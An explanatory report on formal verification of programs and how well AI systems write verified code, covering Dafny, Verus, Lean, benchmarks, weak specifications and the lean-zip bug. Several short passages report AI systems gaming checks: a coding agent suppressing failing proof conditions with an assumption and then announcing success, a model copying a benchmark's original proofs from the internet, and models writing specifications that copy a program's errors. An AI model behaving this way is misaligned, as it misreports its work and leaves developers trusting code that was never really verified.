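Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, showed in the 1970s how to calculate preconditions. The weakest precondition wp(C, Q) is true in exactly those starting states from which C is certain to finish with Q true. In the example, r ≥ b + 10 would also guarantee r ≥ 0 afterward, but it rules out starting states that would have been fine. The weakest precondition is r ≥ b. For commands without loops, a program can calculate it by simple rules:

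```
wp(x := e, Q)               =  Q with e in place of x
wp(C; D, Q)                 =  wp(C, wp(D, Q))
wp(if B then C else D, Q)   =  (B → wp(C, Q)) and (not B → wp(D, Q))
```

The calculation runs backward through the program. To find what must hold before `r := r − b` so that r ≥ 0 holds after it, one replaces r with r − b in r ≥ 0, which gives r − b ≥ 0. Proving the program correct then means proving that P implies wp(C, Q). That implication is a verification condition, an ordinary formula about numbers that contains no program code.

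A proof about a loop also needs a loop invariant, because the number of passes depends on the input. Whoever writes the proof supplies this invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and that every pass preserves. By induction, it then holds after any number of passes.

### Dividing by repeated subtraction

The following Dafny program divides by subtracting b from a until less than b remains. In Dafny, `requires` marks a precondition and `ensures` marks a postcondition. The last line before the loop's body gives a quantity that gets smaller on every pass.

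```
method Divide(a: int, b: int) returns (q: int, r: int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
  ensures  a == q * b + r && 0 <= r < b
{
  q := 0;
  r := a;
  while r >= b
    invariant a == q * b + r && r >= 0
    decreases r
  {
    r := r - b;
    q := q + 1;
  }
}
```

To find out what a pass requires, start from the invariant and work backward through the loop's body:

```
wanted after the pass:      a = q × b + r              and  r ≥ 0
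before  q := q + 1 :        a = (q + 1) × b + r        and  r ≥ 0
before  r := r − b :        a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b)  and  r − b ≥ 0
```

The bottom line must follow from the invariant and the loop test r ≥ b. Adding conditions for the start, the exit and termination gives four formulas to prove:

```
Start:        a ≥ 0 and b > 0
              →  a = 0 × b + a  and  a ≥ 0

Pass:         a = q × b + r  and  r ≥ 0  and  r ≥ b
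              →  a = (q + 1) × b + (r − b)  and  r − b ≥ 0

Exit:         a = q × b + r  and  r ≥ 0  and  r < b
              →  a = q × b + r  and  0 ≤ r < b

Termination:  b > 0  and  r ≥ 0  and  r ≥ b
              →  0 ≤ r − b < r
```

Dividing 17 by 5 goes like this:

| Passes completed | q | r | q × 5 + r | Is r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
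| 2 | 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 17 | no |

The fourth column never changes, and when the loop stops, 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. The table covers only one input, but the Pass condition covers every state that satisfies the invariant, including states that no run reaches. For example, q = −1 and r = 22 satisfy it because −1 × 5 + 22 = 17, and a pass from there leads to q = 0 and r = 17, which satisfy it because 0 × 5 + 17 = 17. The general proof is one line of algebra: (q + 1) × b + (r − b) = q × b + b + r − b = q × b + r. The other conditions are even easier to prove.

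The difficult part is choosing the invariant. The condition r ≥ 0 alone remains true after every pass, but it is too weak to prove the postcondition because it allows the loop to end with q = 9 and r = 2. The postcondition is too strong to use as an invariant because r starts at 17, which is not less than 5.

A mistake in the program makes one of the conditions false. If the loop test were r > b, the Exit condition would require r < b to follow from r ≤ b, which fails when r = b. For example, dividing 15 by 5 would stop with q = 2 and r = 5. If the precondition allowed b to be 0, the Termination condition would fail, because r − 0 is not less than r. The loop would then never end for b = 0, but the other three conditions would still hold. The program would still be partially correct, because partial correctness only requires the answer to be right if the program finishes.

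### Sending the conditions to a solver

Dafny and Verus compute conditions like these and send them to the SMT solver Z3, which looks for a counterexample to each one. For the faulty loop test, one counterexample is a = 15, b = 5, q = 2 and r = 5. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) explains that Dafny can print concrete counterexamples for some failed conditions. Dafny also reports which line caused the failure. An AI system can use the counterexamples and the reported line to repair its program or its invariants.

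A solver may also fail to prove a true condition. The Pass condition multiplies two variables, and no procedure can decide every formula about whole numbers that contains both addition and multiplication. When Z3 fails, the author adds an intermediate fact or a lemma to help it prove the condition. Larger projects need many of these, so a Verus proof can be long even though the solver handles the small steps.

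The trusted base includes the solver and the translation into formulas, which in Verus passes through two intermediate languages, VIR and AIR. A programmer can also bypass the check with the command `assume(false)`, which tells the verifier to accept a contradiction, so every remaining condition holds trivially. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) cites an industrial report of a coding agent that suppressed failing conditions with an assumption and then announced success.

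Philipp had AI agents build a way to check Z3's answers instead of trusting them. The agents modified Z3 to write a certificate for every "unsatisfiable" answer and wrote separate programs to check the certificates. One checker comes from a proof in Isabelle, and another is a faster Rust program verified by Verus. Verus relies on Z3, so this verification depended on the solver that the checker was meant to check. The project therefore ran the checkers on every answer that Z3 had given while Verus was verifying them. All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed, and checking them took about as long as running Verus. Three of the packages were the project's own checkers and the other 17 were small examples, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary Verus code would pass.

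The project also checks the last translation step, from AIR to the solver's format. This took several attempts, because four of six independent reviews found faults in the formal semantics of AIR, even though the agents' own software had reported full success every time. In one case, two programs read a specially crafted symbol differently, so a false query passed every check. Verus's translation from Rust to AIR and its standard library remain in the trusted base.

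### Translating the program into Lean

The other route avoids the solver by turning the program into a function in a proof assistant. For Rust, the tool Charon extracts a simplified form of the program from the compiler, and Aeneas translates that into Lean. Hax, a tool from the company Cryspen, does the whole translation itself. People or AI systems then prove theorems about the Lean function, and Lean's kernel checks every step.

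Lean functions don't change memory, so Aeneas translates a Rust function that changes an array into a Lean function that returns a new array. A loop becomes a recursive function that passes the current values of its variables to the next call. Every translated function returns one of three results: `ok` with a value, `fail` if the Rust function panics, or `div` if the Rust function runs forever. For instance, subtracting a larger unsigned number from a smaller one gives `fail`.

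This adds work that the Dafny example didn't need. If the division program uses unsigned 32-bit numbers, its author must also prove that q + 1 never exceeds the largest such number. This follows from the invariant, because during a pass b is at least 1 and r is at least b, so a = q × b + r is at least q + 1, and a already fits in 32 bits. Verus requires the same proof because it also models Rust's fixed-width numbers.

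The wording of a theorem determines whether it rules out failure. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) gives a theorem that assumes a function returned `ok` and puts an upper limit on its result. This is partial correctness, so a function that always failed would satisfy it. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger form, based on weakest preconditions, which requires the function to return `ok`. Such a theorem rules out panics and endless loops even if its postcondition is just "true".

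This route requires trusting both Lean's kernel and the translator. If Aeneas mistranslates a program, the theorem holds for the Lean function but may not hold for the Rust one. Ganguly and colleagues tested for this by running both versions on the same inputs. Of 2,356 programming problems, 2,045 passed every stage, which included writing the Rust program, translating it and comparing the outputs. The matching outputs are good evidence that those translations are right, but the test covers only the inputs they tried. Klaus and colleagues cite an independent analysis that found differences between some Rust programs and Hax's translations, and they used only simple functions for which they considered Hax reliable.

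De Moura, who created Lean and so has a stake in the matter, prefers this route. He argues that a solver's pass-or-fail answer gives an AI system nothing to learn from. He overstates this, since Dafny also provides counterexamples and error locations. His stronger objection is that proofs relying on a solver's search strategy often break when the solver changes or when someone rewrites a specification in an equivalent form. A stored Lean proof term doesn't depend on a search in this way.

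### How well AI systems write verified code

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, measured how often AI models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. Their collection has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They tested nine models on the ones that passed quality checks, leaving aside a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications. On most tasks, each model had five attempts:

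| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 27% |

People usually quote the last column, but a developer with one model should have expected the lower rates. The table also isn't a clean comparison of languages, because AI had translated many of the tasks from one language to another. In a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. For similar reasons, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses only 423 of the Lean tasks and leaves out groups whose specifications AI had derived from documentation or informal Python code.

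In the tests by Bursuc and colleagues, the best single model solved 15.3% of VERINA and 3.7% of CLEVER, two smaller Lean collections. VERINA (2025) contains 189 curated problems, which its developers describe as simple and standalone. CLEVER has 161 problems adapted from a well-known set of Python exercises.

About a year later, Ganguly and colleagues reported that their system, EasyProver, had settled (proved or disproved) all 189 VERINA tasks and 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that work in a recent version of Lean. The system uses an unmodified Claude model, which can start further copies of itself to work on parts of a proof. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 verification conditions from industrial code, it settled 597, nine of them by disproof. The best result in an earlier study had been 3%. EasyProver was given fixed statements to prove, while the models in the 2025 tests also had to write the programs.

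These are the best results from single systems in 2026, by language:

| Language | Benchmark | What the AI system has to write | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | DafnyBench | Missing invariants and assertions | 782 | 92.7% |
| Dafny | LCB-Pro-Dafny | Program and proof for a competition problem | 250 | 56.4% |
| Verus | VeruSAGE-Bench | One proof, with supporting lemmas available | 849 | 93.9% |
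| Verus | SeVerus | A main theorem's proof, without its lemmas | 60 | 52 proved |
| Lean | VERINA | Proof or disproof | 189 | 100% |
| Lean | CLEVER | Proof or disproof | 143 | 79.0% |
| Lean | AEGIS | Proof about Rust translated by Aeneas | 2,000 | 52.7% |
| Lean | Vero | Program and proofs for a whole repository | 43 | 27 completed |

Success rates are much lower on tasks that resemble real development. Ganguly and colleagues created AEGIS because EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in other benchmarks. In AEGIS, one AI agent writes a Rust program, Aeneas translates it, and another agent writes claims about the translation. With 30 minutes for each claim, EasyProver proved 84.1% of the claims about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that state a full contract for a function. Some of the claims it did not prove may be false.

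For *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) took projects that people had already verified and removed the supporting lemmas a few at a time. At the first level, an agent has to prove one missing lemma. At the last, it has to prove the main theorem without any of the original lemmas. GPT-6 Sol reached the last level for 52 of 60 theorems but could reliably solve only about 35% of all the levels. The numbers differ because long proofs have many more levels than short ones. One theorem, about software that manages clusters of computers, accounts for 894 of the 2,784 levels in the sample, and the model reliably got only as far as level 23 on it. In an early trial with internet access, the model downloaded the original project and copied its proofs in 11 attempts, so Silva and colleagues discarded those results and cut off the connection.

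Whole repositories present a similar difficulty. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects containing 2,705 specifications. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it left unproved tended to depend on the same few missing invariants, which an agent working on one theorem at a time is unlikely to find.

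An agent that writes both the program and the proof can make the proof easier by choosing a simpler program. Breen and colleagues ran 127 verified Dafny solutions to easy and medium competition problems on the competition's own tests. Only 38 passed; the other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Converting Dafny to Python caused some of the slowness, but the specifications also set no limit on running time, so the agents had no reason to look for faster algorithms.

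A verifier's acceptance rate can be nearly meaningless. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that uses Dafny as a step toward writing Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's 1,640 solutions to one set of exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition. For most of the others, Dafny had proved little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification file, though a postcondition can be meaningful without doing so.

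The rates fall much further if the AI system has to start from an ordinary description and write the specification too. On 687 problems from the VeriContest benchmark, Vempaty and colleagues report that their own system fully succeeded in 7.79% of attempts. They cite 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single try by Claude Opus 4.7. Newer models would probably do better. Even among the formally verified programs from Vempaty and colleagues' system, 14.8% failed hidden tests, most likely because the specification did not match the problem.

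### Real projects and their costs

The usual benchmark for the effort verification takes is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) reports that, as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and its proof had taken 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of C.

A recent geometry library that computes the overlap of two three-dimensional shapes has a similar imbalance. *Formally verified 3D CSG*, by its developer, permute, reports a 93-line specification, a program of more than 1,000 lines and a proof of more than 60,000 lines. AI wrote the program and the proof, while the developer guided it through a series of milestones. The proof has about 60 lines for each line of code, well over twice the ratio for seL4, but no person had to write or read it. The developer does not report the cost.

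The proof covers only the library's own calculations, which use exact fractions. A demonstration program once displayed shapes with holes because unverified code overflowed while converting those fractions for the graphics card. Exact fractions are slow, and several programmers who commented on the project wanted a version that uses floating-point numbers.

Klaus and colleagues verified parts of two cryptographic projects for the Ethereum Foundation. The code belongs to zero-knowledge virtual machines, which run a program and produce a short proof that they ran it correctly, so others don't have to repeat the computation. A mistake in the underlying arithmetic could invalidate every such proof. For one of the eight pieces of Rust code they worked on, the team proved that 13 arithmetic operations never overflow and that the result matches an abstract definition in a Lean library. Their proof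 assumes that all inputs are less than a prime p and that p² fits in 64 bits, which keeps each product within range.

Aeneas couldn't translate even this short function, which works for many kinds of number, so the team wrote a simpler version for 64-bit numbers and verified that. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the Lean proof covers only the simpler one. For another function they stated six theorems. An AI prover called Aleph proved two in February 2026, and the other four still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the team published its account in May. People had to find the loop invariants and choose the specifications.

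Runtime Verification, the company behind that work, then turned to the Linux kernel, which contains more than 90,000 lines of Rust. *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the team first asked the maintainers of Binder what was worth proving. Binder passes messages between apps and system services on more than three billion Android devices, so it constantly reads data that an attacker may have written. The maintainers wanted proof that no input could make Binder panic and that it always cleans up exactly what it has set up.

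The team has proved the first property for the part of Binder that decodes incoming data: for every input, it returns either a valid object or an error code. This doesn't show that the decoder works, since a decoder that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem is still useful because it rules out panics, and a panic in the kernel can bring down the whole device. The theorem applies to a modified version of the code, because Binder stores several kinds of object in the same 40 bytes using a union, a feature Aeneas doesn't support. The team replaced the union with a 40-byte array and added checks that the compiler enforces to keep the two layouts identical. The proof assumes one axiom, about a function that gives the size of a type.

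Neither project reports what its proofs cost, so nobody can compare them with seL4 directly, but benchmarks give some idea. According to Silva and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the VeruSAGE tasks at an average of $13.65 each, or about $11,600 for all 849. In their own tests, GPT-6 Sol cost about $1.70 per attempt, and GPT-6 Luna did nearly as well for about 35 cents. These sums are very small next to seL4's 20 person-years. But most of the seL4 team's work went into things that a benchmark either supplies in advance, such as the specification and a verifiable design, or removes for the agent to rediscover, such as the invariants.

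Kleppmann, a computer scientist, predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification common in ordinary software development. He argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, but that AI was about to make proofs much cheaper. Developers would also need verification more, he thought, because they would rather have a proof that AI-written code is correct than review it themselves. He expected the need for a change of culture to soon be the limiting factor.

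The prediction about cost has held up well. Models now write most of the proofs in earlier benchmarks, and one person with an AI agent can produce a 60,000-line proof. Kleppmann was too confident in calling it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, since people found faults in Lean's kernel a few months later. But better checkers have already reduced that risk, which was never the main obstacle to wider use of formal verification.

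The evidence that verification is becoming common is weaker. Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, which controls what users of a system may do, and Microsoft is using it on a cryptographic library. Specialists led the Ethereum and Linux projects, and each covered a small part of a larger system. Culture seems a smaller obstacle than the tools' limited support for ordinary code and the work of deciding what to prove. As proofs become easier to produce, verification will probably spread first to software with a short and stable specification, such as parsers, compression and cryptography. Specifying in 93 lines what a payroll system or a web shop should do is much harder, and the people who run it may soon change the requirements.

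## What a proof about a program leaves uncovered

A program can meet its specification and still crash, run too slowly or give an answer that nobody wanted. The proof covers only the behavior the specification mentions, and it assumes that everything the program relies on works, including the compiler and the processor. Both limits affected the compression program lean-zip within months of its announcement.

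### The lean-zip case

Early in 2026 Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used C compression library, in Lean. De Moura describes the experiment in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* With minimal guidance, Claude wrote a readable Lean version, which passed the library's existing tests. It then proved several theorems. This is the most important one, with d for the data and k for the compression level:

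```
for all d and k:   size(d) < 2³⁰   →   decompress(compress(d, k)) = ok(d)
```

If someone compresses less than 2³⁰ bytes (about a gigabyte) at any level and decompresses the result, the decompressor reports success and returns exactly the original bytes. The size limit is the theorem's only hypothesis, and de Moura calls it an artifact of the proof. The limit bounds the "fuel", a step count that guarantees a function stops. In a later version, which Lean's developers presented in June, the caller chooses a maximum output size and the data only has to fit within it.

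This theorem alone does not show that lean-zip compresses anything, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also covers only files made by lean-zip's own compressor, while an attacker can send any file. The evidence that lean-zip follows the real zlib format comes partly from tests. Senjak (2018) had earlier proved in Rocq that a compressor and decompressor for the same format undo each other. The standard is written in English, so Senjak also relied on tests to support a formal version of it.

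In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan looked for faults in lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes removing the theorems and documentation from a copy of the code so that Claude wouldn't learn it was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 48 handmade files modeled on known attacks. In 105,823,818 runs, four inputs crashed the program, and the search found two faults.

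Both faults involve the same unchecked number. The header of a ZIP file gives the size of the compressed data inside, and lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. This is a denial of service, an attack that makes a program unavailable. No proof was wrong, because nobody had written any theorems about the archive reader.

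The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ support code that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. But 64-bit arithmetic starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴, so the largest possible n gave a very small result:

```
n       =  2⁶⁴ − 1
24 + n  =  2⁶⁴ + 23,  which wraps around to 23
```

The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read file data past their end. The proof was again correct, but its assumption that the runtime works was false. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. According to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.29.1, released on April 14, the developers fixed the fault and added checks to related code so that similar mistakes would cause a crash instead of corrupting memory.

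In the Hacker News thread *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a commenter called ctmnt objected to Gopinathan's title because Gopinathan had found no errors in the proved code. Gopinathan agrees in the article that the proved code had no known errors, and calls this the remarkable result. Others replied that users run the whole program, and that someone whose computer is attacked doesn't care which layer failed.

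Both sides are right about different claims. The theorem still holds, but anyone who took "verified" to mean that the program couldn't crash was mistaken. Gopinathan blurred the distinction by calling the stripped copy "purely the verified code", although it included the unverified archive reader.

zlib, the C original, has a worse record. Its home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a recently fixed bug that could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer. Much of lean-zip's better record comes from the language rather than the theorem, because Lean, like Java, doesn't let ordinary code write outside an array.

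### Specifications that allow wrong answers

A specification can also be too weak for the code it does cover. This Dafny program claims to sort a list of numbers:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires the numbers in the output b to be in ascending order. The program returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program meets its specification. Repairing the specification takes several attempts:

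| The output must be in ascending order and ... | A wrong output still allowed for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| (nothing more) | [ ] |
| have the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| have the same length and contain the same values | [1, 1, 3] |
| contain each value as often as the input does | none |

In Dafny, the last version needs one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. A multiset is a collection in which order doesn't matter but repetition does.

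Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, make this kind of weakness precise. Let A(x) be the set of outputs that a specification allows for the input x:

```
strong:      A(x) has exactly one member for every permitted x
weak:        A(x) has more than one member for some permitted x
infeasible:  A(x) is empty for some permitted x
vacuous:     no x is permitted
```

A weak specification isn't always a mistake. If a program sorts customers by name, two people called Kim may come out in either order, and whether this matters depends on how someone will use the list.

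To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that also meets it and an input for which the two programs return different results. One benchmark problem asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given length. The postcondition requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

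To show that a specification is strong, the tool generates a small program that calls the method twice on the same input, and Dafny tries to prove that the outputs match. Dafny checks a call using only the method's specification, not its body, so the proof can succeed only if the specification allows no more than one output for a given input.

Vacuous specifications come from contradictory preconditions. Suppose a method for withdrawing money has this one:

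```
requires amount > balance && amount <= balance
```

No input satisfies the precondition, so every verification condition is vacuously true. The method could empty the account and still pass verification. Few people would write two contradictory conditions on one line, but the conditions might be in definitions hundreds of lines apart. Silva and colleagues check for this by adding `assert false` at the end of the program. If Dafny proves the assertion, the assumptions contradict each other, but a failed proof doesn't rule out a contradiction, because the solver may have missed it.

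A small logical error in a specification can let a wrong program pass verification. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) gives a draft postcondition for a program that tests whether an array is a rotated sorted list. The postcondition required that if the program returns true, the array has this property, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. Changing "if" to "if and only if" fixes the error.

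The opposite mistake makes a specification impossible to meet. The specification "If the input is positive, the output is its square root" allows any output for −4. If it is written instead as "The input is positive and the output is its square root", it is false for −4 whatever the program returns, so no program can meet it for every input.

### Properties that nobody specified

A specification of a program's output usually leaves out its running time. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean program for decompressing files in the Zstandard format. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of its decoding table. One of these, which previously would have been only a comment in the code, is that for each symbol, exactly one state leads to each possible next state. The decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one, and none of the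 theorems cover its speed. A specification can just as easily leave out memory use, as happened with lean-zip's archive reader.

Running time can also leak secrets. Suppose a program compares a password with the correct one and stops at the first wrong character. It always returns the right answer, but an attacker who times it can learn how many characters were right and guess the rest one by one. A specification that covers only the answer doesn't forbid this. De Moura proposes separately requiring that no branch or memory access in cryptographic code depend on a secret. A proof can establish this, but only with a semantics that records branches and memory accesses as well as results.

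Sometimes people specify a substitute because the real requirement is too hard to express. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses verified versions of leftpad, a small function that adds characters to the left of a text until it has a given width. In the proofs, width is the number of characters as the computer stores them. A Hebrew letter with accents takes up one position on the screen but is stored as several characters, so the Lean version adds too little padding. Even counting visible characters correctly wouldn't guarantee alignment, since five capital Ms are wider than five vertical bars in most fonts.

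Specifications of separate components can also miss a property of the whole system. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* claims that components proved against a shared specification are correct in combination. A commenter in a forum discussion of the essay replied that failures in combination are among the most common failures of verified code. For example, one component might resend any payment request that gets no reply, and another might carry out every request it receives. Each meets its own specification, but if a reply is lost, the payment is made twice. De Moura's claim holds if the shared specification requires each payment to happen once, but someone has to think to include that requirement.

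### When an AI system writes the specification

The ladder specification came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model wrote one deliberately strong and one deliberately weak specification for each problem. Silva and colleagues rechecked the labels and found that, in files with a single method, 70.2% of the specifications labeled strong were weak.

Other studies found similar weaknesses in specifications by older or smaller models:

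- *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed 115 failures of a small model trained to write Dafny. In 60 of them the specification was weaker than the reference, and in four it was trivial.
- *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) asked models to add checks to correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, scored 0.63 for checks that held on the correct program but only 0.26 for checks that also caught faulty versions. A typical useless check is that a list's length is at least zero.
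- The vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues includes a specification for convolution, a way of combining two lists of numbers, that fixes only the length of the output. A list of zeros would do.

Low scores can reflect failed proofs rather than bad specifications. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications by having a model prove in Rocq that they accept known correct results. Only 28.05% of the best model's specifications passed the full set of tests. But the same model completed the proofs for only 30.49% of specifications carefully written by experts, so much of the apparent weakness was in the proving.

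Recent models do much better on short, clearly described problems. Feng and colleagues combined GPT-5.2 with automated tests and found that the resulting specifications matched the intended meaning for all but 5 of 188 problems. The human-written reference specifications had more errors, 16 in 189. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined the 161 human-written specifications in the CLEVER benchmark and found 80 arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In 15 problems, the specification had "and" where it needed "if ... then".

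In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that it later judged valid for 157 of the same 161 problems. Claude was grading its own work, but Sosso and colleagues inspected its reasoning and found it reliable. Proving programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed human-written specifications, and Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the rest.

The picture is worse when the model can see a faulty program while writing the specification. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 903 wrong C programs from programming contests. They gave models each program and the original problem without revealing that the program was wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. Each of three models produced a faithful one for only about a quarter of the programs:

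| Model | Faithful specifications | Wrong program passed because the specification copied its error | Wrong program passed because the specification was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 | 36 | 33 |

Most of the other attempts didn't compile, had some other mistake or were too complicated to classify. GPT-5.5 had 303 unclassified attempts, so its true rate may be higher. Wang and colleagues had also turned off the models' extended reasoning. Still, GPT-5.5 copied the program's error more than four times as often as it wrote a specification that was merely too weak.

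Copying the code into the specification makes verification easier even when the program is correct. One contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks how many cells the nth diamond has. The program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification, and verification succeeded at once. When it was also given the problem, it translated the step-by-step definition instead, and the solver couldn't prove that the formula matches it. The second specification is better because the first only establishes that the program returns the value of its own formula, but a developer who judged specifications by how often they verify would prefer the first.

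If one model writes both the program and the specification, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of $100 or more, and the model reads this as "more than $100". The program will match the specification, the proof will succeed, and a customer who spends exactly $100 will pay too much. If two people wrote the program and the specification separately, both could still make this mistake, but that would be less likely.

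Requiring a model to deliver a proof encourages it to write whatever is easiest to prove. A forum commenter reported seeing AI-written specifications that define "valid" as "P or Q" and then prove that something with neither P nor Q isn't valid. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that existing methods for generating specifications also don't check whether the model changed the program to fit the specification.

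An obvious remedy is to write the specification from the request alone, before any code exists. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this in which the model first worked out the preconditions and postconditions without seeing the code, but this hardly helped by itself. With further rounds of revision, the share of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose from 25% to 29%. However, GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse, apparently because it couldn't tell when to stop adjusting. Examples from the user are a more independent check, because the user knows what an order of exactly $100 should cost.

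### What lies beneath the source code

Most proofs about programs stop at the source code, and the machine runs something else. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel whose proof took 20 person-years, publish a list of what their proofs assume. The main assumptions are:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | The kernel could mix up two programs' data when switching between them |
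| The startup code is correct | The kernel could start in a state that the proof rules out |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor could use out-of-date memory contents or permissions |
| The hardware follows its manual and nobody has tampered with it | Any guarantee could fail |
| Devices that write directly to memory are under control | A network card could overwrite the kernel |
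| No information leaks through timing | One program could learn another's secrets |

seL4's proof of confidentiality covers information that passes through memory and other modeled channels, but not what a program can infer from delays. A published list of a proof's assumptions lets users check each one against their planned use. Most verified software comes without such a list, so users have to work out the assumptions themselves.

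seL4's 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. Csmith, a tool that Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described in 2011, tests compilers by generating random C programs, compiling each with several compilers and comparing the results. It found wrong output from every compiler they tried, including CompCert, most of which has a correctness proof in Rocq. CompCert's errors were in its front end, which had no proof at the time. After its developers fixed them, about six processor-years of testing found no wrong output.

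Csmith also exposed a gap in CompCert's formal model of PowerPC processors. Silva and colleagues note that the model didn't limit the width of a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction that was legal in the model but didn't exist on the real processor, even though the proof was correct about the model.

Distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, depend on even more code outside the proof. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 faults. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols. The tool faults came closest to a wrong proof, since a faulty tool can report success without a valid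 proof.

One of the specification faults resembles the repeated payment. When a client gets no reply, it sends its request again, and IronFleet recognizes the duplicate and carries out the request only once. But Silva and colleagues recount that IronFleet's specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate check with a small patch, and the broken program still passed verification. Silva and colleagues also cite a later tool, IronSpec, which found ten specification faults in six verified Dafny systems. Each fault would have let an incorrect program pass.

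Spectre, a family of attacks made public in January 2018, exploits the hardware a program runs on. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions that follow. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. Suppose a program checks that a position is inside an array before reading it. An attacker can train the processor to predict that the check will succeed, so that it briefly reads a secret outside the array and uses the secret to choose another memory location to read. The processor discards the results, but the contents of that location stay in the cache, where access is faster. By timing later reads, the attacker can work out the secret.

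A proof that a program never reads outside an array remains correct under Spectre, because the processor's manual describes only the results the processor keeps. Spectre breaks the assumption that the work it discards has no visible effects. seL4's confidentiality proof also remains correct because it explicitly excluded timing, but a user who needs secrecy against timing attacks has to get it some other way.

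### How the uncovered part can shrink

A proof about a compiler can replace the assumption that it works. CompCert's main theorem is that the compiled program behaves only in ways that the source program allows, provided that the source program has no undefined behavior. With a proof about the source, this gives a chain:

```
the source program meets its specification            proved
the compiled program behaves as the source allows     proved
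the processor behaves as its formal model describes   assumed
──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
the running program meets its specification
```

The proofs in the chain can be combined only if they use the same definitions. If an addition can't overflow under the first proof's definitions but the compiler's proof leaves overflow undefined, the chain has a gap even though both proofs are correct.

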